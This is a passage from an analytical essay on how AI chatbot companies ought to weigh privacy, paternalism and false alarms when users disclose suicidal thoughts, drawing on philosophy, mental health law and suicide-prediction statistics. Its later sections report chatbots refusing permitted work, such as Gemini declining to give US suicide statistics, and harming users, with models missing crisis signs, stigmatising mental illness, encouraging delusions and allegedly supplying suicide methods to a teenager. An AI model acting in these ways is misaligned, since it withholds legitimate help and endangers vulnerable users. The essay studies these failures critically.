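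Mill's principle protects only people of mature faculties, so it does little for anyone the powerful can classify as immature, much as husbands in Illinois could once classify their wives as insane. Just after excluding children from the principle, Mill also excluded whole peoples he called barbarians, and he thought despotism over them legitimate if it improved them.

### Soft and hard paternalism

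Feinberg turned Mill's exceptions into a general distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism means stopping a choice that is not truly the person's own, for example because they are confused or under pressure. Hard paternalism means overruling a competent adult's voluntary choice because it is bad for them. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism. In a passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, he concluded that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. A soft paternalist could therefore stop the man at the bridge to ask whether he knows about the danger, but would have to let him go if he knew and had freely decided to die.

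Few choices are wholly voluntary, so Feinberg requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough". Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that duress, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste and an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking all make a choice less voluntary. The standard rises with the size and permanence of the harm. It is therefore highest for suicide, which gives a rescuer considerable latitude to intervene. But if the standard is so high that nobody in distress could meet it, soft paternalism permits everything that hard paternalism does.

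A soft paternalist also cannot justify force by predicting that the person will be grateful later. On Arneson's reading, Feinberg's test is the quality of the choice when it is made. Older smokers may regret having started, but their regret does not make the original decision any less their own. Gratitude is also far from universal. *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment* (Sjöstrand, Sandman and colleagues, 2015) summarises earlier research in which many patients considered their involuntary treatment justified but a substantial number still disapproved of it.

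Arneson defends hard paternalism. He argues that no right holds regardless of the consequences, and that interferences differ in how much self-determination they take away. A seat-belt law takes away very little, far less than a government that dictates everyone's religion. When the interference is slight and the person stands to lose a great deal, he considers it fanatical to insist on the right. A short delay before an irreversible act seems to be such a case. But the burden of an intervention is hard to estimate. An hour's conversation may burden the user little, but a police visit that ends on a locked ward is a much greater burden, and the company that requested the visit doesn't bear it.

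Overriding someone's wishes might also be justified on contractualist grounds, if everyone would reasonably agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, since we know any of us may become depressed, we might all accept short-term interventions against suicide to find out whether we are depressed and to try to treat it. However, this agreement is hypothetical. Judi Chamberlin, who treated force as incompatible with help, would presumably have refused. A user's actual consent, given in advance, would be much better evidence. Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only brief interventions that include an attempt to find out what is wrong.

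### Szasz's right to suicide

Thomas Szasz, the psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth, rejected even a brief forced delay. In *Self-Ownership or Suicide Prevention?* (2004), he argued that people own themselves, so they have a right to kill themselves and the state may not forcibly stop them. He added that locking someone up because he might commit a crime already violates civil rights, and that suicide is not a crime. The argument also assumes that suicide is voluntary, and in *Suicide as a Moral Issue* (1999) he insisted that it is an action, not the result of a disease.

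Szasz did little to prove that premise. He assumed, before looking at any particular case, that suicide has nothing to do with illness. But whether illness produced a decision depends on the person who made it. Someone who obeys a threatening voice during a psychotic episode is not obviously exercising ownership of himself, so one can accept self-ownership and still question whether the decision is his. Szasz also claimed that there was no evidence that suicide prevention works. He pointed to the high suicide rate among psychiatrists and to hospitals' liability for patients' deaths, but we can't infer from either how many patients would have died without intervention.

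Szasz's complaint about contracts is harder to dismiss. A plumber has to deliver what the customer ordered, but a psychiatrist may impose what the patient has refused and will not be bound by an agreement with the patient. A chatbot company is in a similar position if it invites users to confide in its product and keeps the power to pass on what they write. Someone who rejects the rest of Szasz's case could still conclude that the company must tell users about that power before they confide.

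### Need, rescue and incompetence

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö compared rules for when doctors may treat someone by force. *Coercive Measures in Psychiatry* (Chieze, Clavien et al., 2021) describes three that apply to a person who has a mental illness, needs treatment for it and does not agree to have it. The need model permits forced treatment in all such cases. The life rescue model also requires that the person's life be at risk without treatment. The incompetency model instead requires that the person be unable to make an autonomous decision about their medical needs. Tännsjö prefers the incompetency model because it respects autonomy as far as possible. In *Forensic Psychiatry and Human Rights*, he accepts compulsory treatment for people who are both dangerous to themselves and incapable of such a decision.

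Swedish law is closer to the need model. It requires a serious psychiatric disorder and an imperative need for care, but it allows doctors to treat a patient who refuses even if that patient is capable of deciding. Sjöstrand and colleagues interviewed eight psychiatrists in the Stockholm area about how they use this power. One described a patient who had threatened suicide in a letter to a counsellor but was calm and showed no severe symptoms when she met him. She had him admitted involuntarily "after much hesitation". Another had respected a depressed patient's refusal of medication, but said he could not have waited if she had planned a suicide attempt for later that week. These doctors gave more weight to the risk of death than to the patient's ability to decide. Several interviewees, however, doubted that suicide risk alone was always enough, and eight interviews are too few to show how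 common any of these views is.

### The capacity test

The incompetency model needs some way of telling who can decide. The version of the capacity test most widely used in the United States, by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, looks for four abilities:

- Understanding: the person grasps the relevant information, such as what the illness is and what the treatment does.
- Appreciation: they recognise that the information applies to them.
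- Reasoning: they can compare the options and their consequences.
- Expressing a choice: they can communicate a decision.

Under English law, a person has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand and retain the relevant information, use or weigh it, and communicate their decision. Chieze and colleagues note that "using or weighing" may not mean quite the same as appreciating and reasoning. Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, and the law presumes that adults have it. Neither a diagnosis nor a refusal disproves it. Many authors they review regard incapacity as necessary to justify coercion, but not sufficient.

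Depression makes appreciation especially hard to judge. A woman may know that most people with her illness improve, compare the treatments sensibly and say clearly that she wants none of them, yet be certain that she won't improve herself. A doctor who finds that she lacks appreciation may have detected her illness or may simply disagree with her. Some philosophers would also require that a person's values be authentically their own. That might identify a wish to die that comes from depression, but it would also let the assessor judge the patient's values.

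In 2006 the New Zealand legal scholar John Dawson and George Szmukler, who helped devise the ladder of pressures, proposed replacing special mental health law with a single law based on decision-making capacity. A capable adult may refuse treatment for a physical illness, even if refusing means death, but most mental health laws let doctors overrule a capable adult whose illness is mental. Dawson and Szmukler saw no good reason for this difference and considered it discriminatory. Their law would allow involuntary treatment only for people who lack capacity, whether because of psychosis, dementia or a head injury, and would keep the procedural safeguards of commitment law. Northern Ireland passed a law of this kind in 2016 but has brought only part of it into force.

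Following a capacity rule can mean letting a patient die, as a case from England shows. In 2007 Kerrie Wooltorton, aged 26, came to hospital after harming herself, with a letter refusing life-saving treatment. The doctors concluded that she had capacity and did not treat her, and she died. A coroner later found that treating her against her will would have been unlawful. Critics asked how anyone could be sure of her capacity in an emergency, and whether the doctors should have used mental health law. Supporters of a single law can answer that doctors should keep a patient alive while real doubt about capacity remains. But once that doubt is gone, the law would allow some deaths that doctors following the life rescue model would try to prevent.

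### The United Nations committee and its critics

The committee that monitors the UN disability convention rejects the capacity test. In its General Comment No. 1 of 2014, it concluded that equal legal capacity requires governments to replace "substitute" decision-making with support. *An end to coercion* describes substitute decision-making as legally allowing a clinician or official to overrule someone they consider mentally incapacitated. Under supported decision-making, other people may explain the options or help the person communicate, but the person decides. The committee objects that capacity tests are applied mainly to disabled people, and that those who fail lose a basic right because of a test that is supposed to assess the inner workings of the mind. If nobody can establish what a person wants, even after serious effort, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation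 of the person's will and preferences, not their own view of what is best for the person.

The committee's supporters can point to a long record of abuse. *An end to coercion* lists the suppression of political dissent and the physical and sexual abuse of patients. The UN's special rapporteur on the right to health declared in 2017 that coercion was unjustified, was a failure of the system and should end, according to *Protection of human rights during involuntary treatment in mental healthcare services*. *From Mental Health Industry to Humane Care* relays psychiatric survivors' complaint that this debate often takes place without them. It also argues that the prospect of coercion keeps away people who would otherwise have sought help.

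Many psychiatrists think the committee has gone too far. *CRPD implementation* quotes Freeman and colleagues, who in 2015 accused it of "reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights". The European Psychiatric Association replied to the rapporteur that coercion should remain a last resort, and that ending it without well-funded alternatives would harm patients. *Legislation and policy for involuntary mental healthcare across countries* reports that by 2024 no government had fully carried out the recommendation to eliminate coercion, but this is stronger evidence about politics than about who is right.

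The deepest disagreement concerns people whose wishes conflict. Szmukler has argued that a person's will, meaning their lasting values and commitments, can differ from what they prefer during a crisis. For example, a man who has spent years recovering from depression and looking after his children may ask during a relapse to be left to die. Following his will against his stated preference is very close to soft paternalism, but following the preference may help to destroy what he has cared about most. General Comment No. 1 gives an answer for cases in which nobody can tell what the person wants, but that answer does not fit this case because the man has stated his preference.

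### What the evidence on ambivalence supports

The best case for intervening is that suicidal crises are often short, many people in them also want to live, and death cannot be undone, so a delay protects the wish that is more likely to last. One can accept this argument without believing that suicide is always irrational.

Good evidence supports the claim that suicidal crises can be short. In 2009, psychiatrist Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues reported on interviews with 82 patients who had recently attempted suicide. Nearly half recalled making the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode. Their memories may be inaccurate, and other people have suicidal thoughts for years, but few of these patients described a settled plan.

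In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one public site in California between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. In 2002, David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves, mostly hospital patients. Between 0.5% and 2% had died by suicide after one year, and more than 5% after nine years. About 15% had harmed themselves again nonfatally within a year.

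These findings contradict the belief that people who are stopped will keep trying until they die. They do not show how many lives the intervention saved, because neither Seiden nor Owens compared the people who got help with similar people whom nobody had stopped. Both also necessarily left out those who died at the first attempt. Owens included people who had harmed themselves without wanting to die, which probably lowers the share who later died by suicide, but the group's risk was still hundreds of times that of the general population. The people in Seiden's study had someone physically there to stop them. Their situation differs greatly from that of a chatbot user who mentions suicidal thoughts, has made no attempt, and might find a police officer at the door.

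People who survive a suicide attempt do not always agree that they should have been saved. In 2005 Gregg Henriques and colleagues reported that some hospital patients who had survived an attempt were glad to be alive, some were ambivalent, and others wished they had died. Those who wished they had died were more than twice as likely to die by suicide later. The research as a whole makes a strong case for gaining time but a much weaker one for long detention, because the reason for using force ends when the crisis does, which may be within hours.

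### Whose account counts

Any test of whether a choice is voluntary depends on listening to the person who made it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker called it testimonial injustice when a listener, out of prejudice, believes someone less than they deserve. Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in 2017 that psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable to it because people tend to assume that mental illness makes everything a patient says unreliable. Elizabeth Packard's asylum took her refusal to give up her opinions as proof that she was hopelessly insane. A doctor assessing capacity can make the same mistake by counting a refusal of treatment as lack of insight, then citing that lack of insight to overrule the refusal.

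*Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* (Laureano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2024), a review of 35 studies, found poor communication during involuntary admission, a power imbalance that disenfranchised patients, and professionals who often used coercion without a clear rationale. Still, doubting what a patient says is not always unjust. It becomes unjust when doubt about one subject spreads to all the others. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are poisoning him may still be an excellent witness to how staff treated him during his last stay in hospital.

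A chatbot could spread doubt in this way without knowing anyone's diagnosis. ChatGPT's safety summaries of earlier conversations may help it notice that a user is getting worse, but could also make an ordinary complaint about a bad week look like a warning sign. A user who has never mentioned suicide and writes calmly and well may be believed more readily than they should be.

### One user, several answers

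In one version of the case, the adult who asked the chatbot to tell nobody is 34, has thought about suicide since losing her job, and has no plan. She knows what a crisis line does and has decided not to call one. She doesn't want her sister to know because her sister would panic. In a harder version, she is thinking just as clearly but says she will act tonight. In a third, she also says she will act tonight, but believes that a voice has ordered her to.

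The table applies each position to these cases. Most of the arguments are about force or medical treatment, so applying them to an alert requires interpretation.

| Position | Clear-headed, no plan | Clear-headed, about to act | Obeying a voice, about to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's liberty principle | Persuade her | Persuade her, unless the crisis prevents reflection | Alert someone |
| Feinberg's soft paternalism | Persuade her | Intervene briefly if it is unclear whether the choice is hers | Alert someone |
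| Arneson's hard paternalism | Alert someone only if the benefit clearly outweighs the intrusion | Alert someone | Alert someone |
| Szasz's right to suicide | Persuade her | Persuade her | Persuade her |
| Life rescue model | Respect her request | Alert someone if she is mentally ill and needs treatment | Alert someone |
| Incompetency model, or a single capacity law | Respect her request | Respect her request once her capacity is clear | Alert someone |
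| UN committee | Offer support | Offer support | Offer support, and interpret her will if it is unclear |

There is wide agreement against sending an alert about the woman with no plan. Even a hard paternalist would need to show that an alert would do her more good than harm, which is difficult if it leads her to stop confiding in anyone. The dispute is mostly about the woman who is clear-headed and about to act. Her plan to act tonight does not make the choice any less her own, but it leaves less time to find out whether it is. This is why the distinction between soft and hard paternalism often makes little practical difference in an emergency. A company that cannot tell whether she is thinking clearly can send help on soft grounds, to find out, although sending armed officers is a poor way to do that. The chatbot can first ask her directly, and ask whether she would be willing to involve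 anyone other than her sister.

If the user is 15, the case for telling someone is stronger. Mill's principle never covered children, and *Justifications for coercive care in child and adolescent psychiatry* notes that parents' responsibility for raising their children complicates questions about a young patient's competence and best interests. In England, a child under 16 who understands enough can consent to treatment, but courts have overridden young people's refusals when their lives were at risk. A mature teenager's request for silence therefore deserves weight, though less than an adult's. Because the justification for overriding that request is to protect the teenager, it does not allow the company to alert a violent father whom the teenager fears.

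### Could a chatbot judge capacity from text?

A capable chatbot could probably conduct much of the interview, in plain words and at any hour. One established tool, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, is a structured conversation of about 20 minutes in which a clinician explains the illness and treatment, asks the patient to describe them back, and asks the reasons for the patient's choice. The clinician rates each ability, but there is no pass mark, so the clinician still has to reach a judgement.

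The AI would first have to be clear about which decision it was assessing. The woman's request raises the question of whether she can decide who should know about her thoughts, which is separate from whether she can decide about treatment or ending her life. She might be unable to think clearly about her future and still fully understand what would happen if her sister found out.

Appreciation would be the hardest part to judge. If she says her sister would throw her out, that may be an accurate prediction or a symptom of depression. A clinician can look at her history or, with permission, speak to someone who knows her. The chatbot usually has only her word, and checking it could mean breaking the confidence she asked it to keep. It also can't see whether she is drunk or be certain she is the person typing. Chieze and colleagues observe that patients sometimes tell clinicians what the clinicians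 want to hear. Similarly, users who learn which answers trigger an alert can avoid giving them.

The chatbot may also have influenced the state of mind it is assessing. If it has spent hours agreeing with a user that nothing will improve, the user's hopelessness comes partly from the conversation. A reviewer who reads only the last few messages could mistake that hopelessness for a fixed belief.

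The law presumes that adults have the capacity to make their own decisions, so an uncertain impression from a chat is not enough to override a user's request for privacy when nothing suggests immediate danger. When danger seems immediate, the same uncertainty can justify a short intervention to find out more, preferably by a person who can talk to the user.

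## Detecting danger and raising false alarms

Companies rely mostly on software to detect when a user is in danger. The software starts with signals in what the user writes, the clearest being an explicit statement such as "I want to kill myself." Saltz and Leibowicz also list subtler signals from clinical research, such as talk of being a burden or feeling cut off from other people, and heavier use of personal pronouns. The strongest predictor is past self-harm or a past suicide attempt, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

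A classifier turns the signals into a score, and the system flags any conversation that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are safe. Health systems that score patients' medical records face the same tradeoff. According to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, they compare the results of flagging, for example, the top 1% or the top 5% of scores, and weigh accuracy against the cost and intensity of the help that follows. At some companies, a person reads the flagged conversation before anyone acts on it.

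### Why accurate tests fail on rare events

Researchers usually describe a test's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Someone looking at a flag needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who turn out to be true cases. It also depends on prevalence, meaning how common true cases are among the people tested:

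positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When prevalence is low, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 will attempt suicide in a given period. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 users, which is 9,999 people. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged users are true cases, so the positive predictive value is about 0.9%. It is this low because the 1% error rate applies to nearly ten thousand times as many people as will attempt suicide.

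Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more people who go on to attempt suicide. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 50%, the detector would miss half of these people. It would flag 50 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so its positive predictive value would still be under 5%.

Human review can do better. If a reviewer keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones from the original detector, 81 true cases and about 500 false ones remain, which raises the positive predictive value to about 14%. This assumes that the software and the reviewer err independently, but both read the same words, and a convincing short story about suicide might fool both. If the reviewer kept 20% of the false flags, the value would be about 4%. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for every true one may also stop reading carefully.

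### The Baxstrom patients

Henry Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) describes a 1966 court ruling that accidentally tested how many false alarms psychiatrists had raised. Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault in 1958. Three years later officials moved him to Dannemora, a hospital for mentally ill convicts, and kept him there after his sentence ended because state psychiatrists thought him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. He wrote his own habeas corpus petition, and the Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law by holding him without the jury trial and judicial review available to other patients. A jury then decided that he did not need to stay in hospital. He went free in May 1966 and died during epileptic seizures the following month.

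After the ruling, the state moved 967 patients from Dannemora and a similar hospital, Matteawan, to civil mental hospitals. Staff there were afraid of them, but the patients caused much less trouble than expected. By 1970 about half had spent some time in the community, and only 26 had gone back to a hospital for the criminally insane. Steadman, a sociologist working for the state, studied the records of 246 of the transferred patients in detail. Of the 121 in this sample who left hospital, 21 were later arrested and nine convicted, mostly of minor offences. About 20% of the patients had some record of assault, inside or outside hospital.

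Steadman compared them with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. The approved patients had fewer recorded assaults (6%) and, once released, fewer arrests (12% against 17%). The psychiatrists would have predicted this, but the approved patients were also more often white and at least ten years older on average, and their age may explain much of the difference.

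Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza then looked for a rule that would have identified the violent patients. Of 98 released patients, 14 were later violent. The best rule selected patients who were under 50 and had a more serious criminal record. Of the 36 patients it selected, 11 were later violent. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but 25 of them would have been held unnecessarily. Counting the three violent patients it missed, the rule was wrong 28 times, twice as often as a prediction that nobody would be violent. It would probably do worse on new patients, because Steadman and Cocozza had fitted it to these ones.

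The Baxstrom patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane, so their outcomes are weak evidence about a young man in his first crisis. Half of them were never released, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had been. Steadman (1980), in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, concluded from a wider set of studies that clinical predictions of danger rarely did better than chance. That conclusion was too pessimistic for some settings. In California, 61% of patients held for an extra 180 days as dangerous to others were physically assaultive over the next one to five years, compared with 26% of a matched group held for only 14 days.

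Steadman thought psychiatrists were cautious partly because the public and legislators wanted them to be. A psychiatrist who releases a violent patient finds out, but one who detains a harmless patient may never discover the mistake. Companies have a similar reason to risk false alarms if they expect blame for missed suicides but not for unnecessary police visits.

### Fifty years of predicting suicide

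*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous fifty years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. Few of the studies had examined how risk factors worked together, so Franklin and colleagues recommended machine learning, in which software finds patterns across many factors at once.

Machine learning improved overall accuracy, but suicide was still rare. Belsher and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most were good at ranking people by risk, yet for most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a study of American medical records, found that the 5% of specialist mental health visits with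 the highest risk scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts. But only 5.4% of the patients in this group attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

The largest recent review, Spittal, Guo and colleagues' *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), reached a similar result after combining 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. About 6% of the people flagged died by suicide. Older questionnaires had done about as well, with a figure of 5.5% in Carter, Milner and colleagues' *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*. Some studies reported far better results because researchers had chosen roughly equal numbers of people who had and had not harmed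 themselves, which makes self-harm look more common than it is and inflates the positive predictive value. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a single algorithm would perform in different groups. They used the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case by this ratio. The ratios they found in practice were between 6.5 and 9.9, while the imaginary detector above has a ratio of 90. The table assumes a ratio of 10.

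| What the algorithm predicts | Share affected within a year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The high figure in the last row covers a whole year, which makes it less useful to someone deciding whether to intervene tonight. They need to know about the next few days, when far fewer people will harm themselves.

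More complicated software does not seem to solve the problem. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) tested models on records of more than 25 million visits. A combination of three types of model, using some 1,500 predictors, was barely more accurate than a simple statistical formula using about 100. Chatbots might be better at short-term prediction because they have information that medical records lack, namely what someone writes during the crisis. To find out, a company would have to learn what happened to its users afterwards, which it usually cannot do.

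### What people say and what they will do

Much of this pessimism is about predicting what people will do, but a chatbot's classifier may only need to detect whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts, which a clinician can check by reading it. Such statements are also far more common than attempts. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in a million, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a detector for these signs with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 12%, compared with 0.9% for attempts in the earlier example.

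Correctly detecting what a user said does not show how much danger they are in. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre and estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The other 96 or so are false alarms only if the flag was meant to predict their deaths, and many of them may still want to talk to someone. A correctly flagged statement is therefore a good reason to ask how the user is, but not to assume that they are about to die.

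Tests of chatbots mostly examine whether they recognize danger. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) examined a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote short cases in a patient's voice and varied the details. One case described a 27-year-old man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to the basic version, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

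The researchers then extended the test to 14 versions of cases involving suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of them, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had, the opposite of what a clinician would want. The written advice was more consistent. In the 27-year-old's case, all 32 responses told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians on the study considered acceptable. So ChatGPT Health could advise him to get help soon and still not show him the crisis line. The cases were invented, and the product may have changed since.

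Other tests also found that recognising a crisis and responding well to it are separate skills. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a 2026 comparison, tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. ChatGPT fully recognised the warning signs in 80% of the relevant responses, Gemini in 70% and Doubao in 57%. They gave complete crisis responses much less often, at 40%, 27% and 13% respectively, though these figures rest on only 30 responses per chatbot.

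Saltz and Leibowicz summarise a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handled questions about suicide fairly consistently when the risk was very high or very low, but less consistently when it was in between. Gemini also raised a false alarm by declining to say how many Americans die by suicide each year. In November 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media found that leading chatbots often missed danger when the signs emerged gradually over a long conversation. The chatbots tended to treat each message separately, so they could miss a worsening crisis if no single message looked alarming. Companies have since replaced the models in both tests.

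### Who gets the wrong flag

A detector can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about some people than others. The clearest evidence on race comes from medical records. In 2021 Yates Coley and colleagues reported that two models for predicting suicide after mental health visits worked well for white, Hispanic and Asian patients, but much less well for Black patients and for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Shortreed, Coley and colleagues later found that simple models did about as well as complex ones across racial and ethnic groups, but this does not mean that either type is equally accurate for every group.

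Even equal sensitivity and specificity would not make flags equally reliable. In Shortreed's data, 0.027% of specialist mental health visits by white patients preceded a suicide within 90 days, compared with 0.002% of visits by Black patients. If a detector had the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, a flag on a Black patient would be less than a tenth as likely to be correct as a flag on a white patient. To make flags equally reliable, a company would need different thresholds for the two groups, and it would then miss a larger share of the Black patients in danger.

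Differences in how people use language are another source of error. Frequent use of "I" is a well-known sign of depression, and pronouns are among the cues that Saltz and Leibowicz list. But in 2024 Sunny Rai and colleagues compared social media posts by Black and white Americans and found that the link between "I" and depression held only for the white group. Their software for estimating depression from language did poorly on Black users, even when trained only on Black users' posts. Dialect has also caused false alarms in other software. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that software for detecting offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. Neither study tested a suicide classifier, but together they suggest that one could miss some people's distress and misread other people's ordinary speech.

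Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health for bias using medical cases that differed only in the patient's race or sex. The advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the test was too small to rule out a large gap in either direction.

A diagnosis may also change how a chatbot treats someone. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 study by Moore and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4o expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Such a system might overreact to one user who mentions schizophrenia and go along with another user's delusions. Few companies clearly document how they detect a crisis, so outsiders cannot easily check for either error.

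### How sure a company needs to be

Spittal and colleagues conclude that prediction algorithms are too inaccurate to screen for suicide risk or to decide who gets treatment. For people who come to hospital after harming themselves, they recommend assessing everyone's needs and offering effective help without ranking patients by risk. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already replied to this kind of criticism. Fazel helped develop one of the tools they defend, but their argument does not depend on that tool. They point out that whether a positive predictive value is too low depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the response is harmless and may help with other problems, many false alarms may be tolerable.

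They cite an economic study of American primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be worth its cost even if only 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold was 1.7% for a course of therapy, which costs more. The imaginary detector's 0.9% would meet the threshold for safety planning but not for therapy. These calculations assume that the help works, however, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

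The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when someone really is in danger, *H* the harm of acting when they are not, and *p* the probability that they are in danger. Acting does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, that is, when *p* exceeds *H* / (*H* + *B*). This threshold rises as the response becomes more harmful to people who are safe.

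The next table applies this rule to the earlier example. The weights are illustrative, and readers who think a police visit is more or less harmful can change them.

| Response | False alarms that cancel out one true alarm | Probability needed | Software alone (0.9%) | After human review (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis line | 499 | 0.2% | Justified | Justified |
| Alert a contact the user chose | 19 | 5% | Not justified | Justified |
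| Send the police | 4 | 20% | Not justified | Not justified |

Statisticians call this balance net benefit. It is the number of true alarms minus the number of false ones, with each false alarm weighted by its harm. With the police, each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one, so the 500 false alarms count as 125 and outweigh the 81 true ones. Raising the threshold does not always solve the problem. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* points out that the calculation may show that an intervention is not worth using on anyone. That could be true of police visits if they rarely help, or if they do enough harm to people wrongly taken to hospital.

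Some responses may be mild enough to offer everyone, without predicting who needs them. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* tested a model on people receiving treatment for opioid dependence. If staff would screen someone at even a very small probability of self-harm, the model did no better than screening everyone. It was useful at somewhat higher thresholds, but had almost no net benefit by 10%. A company could similarly put a crisis line in every user's menu, and use a classifier only for responses that would bother people who do not need them.

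The averages in the table also hide differences between individuals. A group of flagged users with an average probability of 14% might include one person at 60% and many at 2%, so the reviewer should judge each case rather than apply the average to everyone. A severe response also requires much stronger evidence than a typical flag provides. A 14% probability is far below the "clear and convincing evidence" that *Addington* requires before a court commits someone. A chatbot can often get better evidence by asking the user directly whether they intend to act and when. If users who are truly at risk were 18 times as likely to answer yes as those flagged by mistake, that answer alone would raise the probability from 0.9% to about 14%, as much as human review did in the example. This assumes that users answer honestly, which is less likely if they fear a police visit.

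## Refusing, redirecting and pressing the user to accept help

Showing a crisis line to someone who does not need it does little harm, so a company can do it on weak evidence. It is harder to decide what the chatbot should do when the user sees the number and keeps typing. The chatbot can end the conversation or keep recommending the crisis line. The company can also pass the user's messages to a different model without telling the user. These responses can leave the user with less help or less control than before, even though no reviewer or police officer is involved.

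### Refusing information and refusing the conversation

When a user says they want to die and asks about methods, a chatbot can refuse to provide methods and still respond to the disclosure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this approach, in which ChatGPT should refuse the unsafe part of a request and respond cautiously to the rest where it safely can.

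The case for refusing to discuss methods is strong. A 2016 review by Gil Zalsman and colleagues found good evidence that limiting access to lethal means prevents suicides. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, explains why delay matters in an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances (*Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Psychiatric Times, 2025). In a crisis, a person can think only of escaping the pain and doesn't realise that the urge will probably weaken within hours or days. Refusing information protects people less than removing the means does, because they can look elsewhere, but it also takes very little from them. Even Thomas Szasz, who defended a right to suicide, meant a right not to be stopped by force, which doesn't oblige anyone to help. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died at sixteen, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT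 gave their son information about methods.

A chatbot that shows a phone number and then stops replying is not obviously coercive, since it does not make the user do anything. Refusing to continue becomes a threat only if the company owes the user the conversation and sets a condition for continuing it. Without a condition, "abandonment" is the better word. Doctors may end their relationship with a patient, but under American law they can be liable for abandonment if they do so during treatment without giving the patient notice or time to find someone else. The states that emptied their psychiatric hospitals without paying for community care did something similar to thousands of patients.

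People whom a company coerces need protection from it, while people whom it abandons need it to stay, or at least to make sure that other help is within reach. But withdrawal can also pressure people unintentionally, because a user who learns that the word "suicide" ends the conversation has good reason not to use it again.

### Who a referral protects

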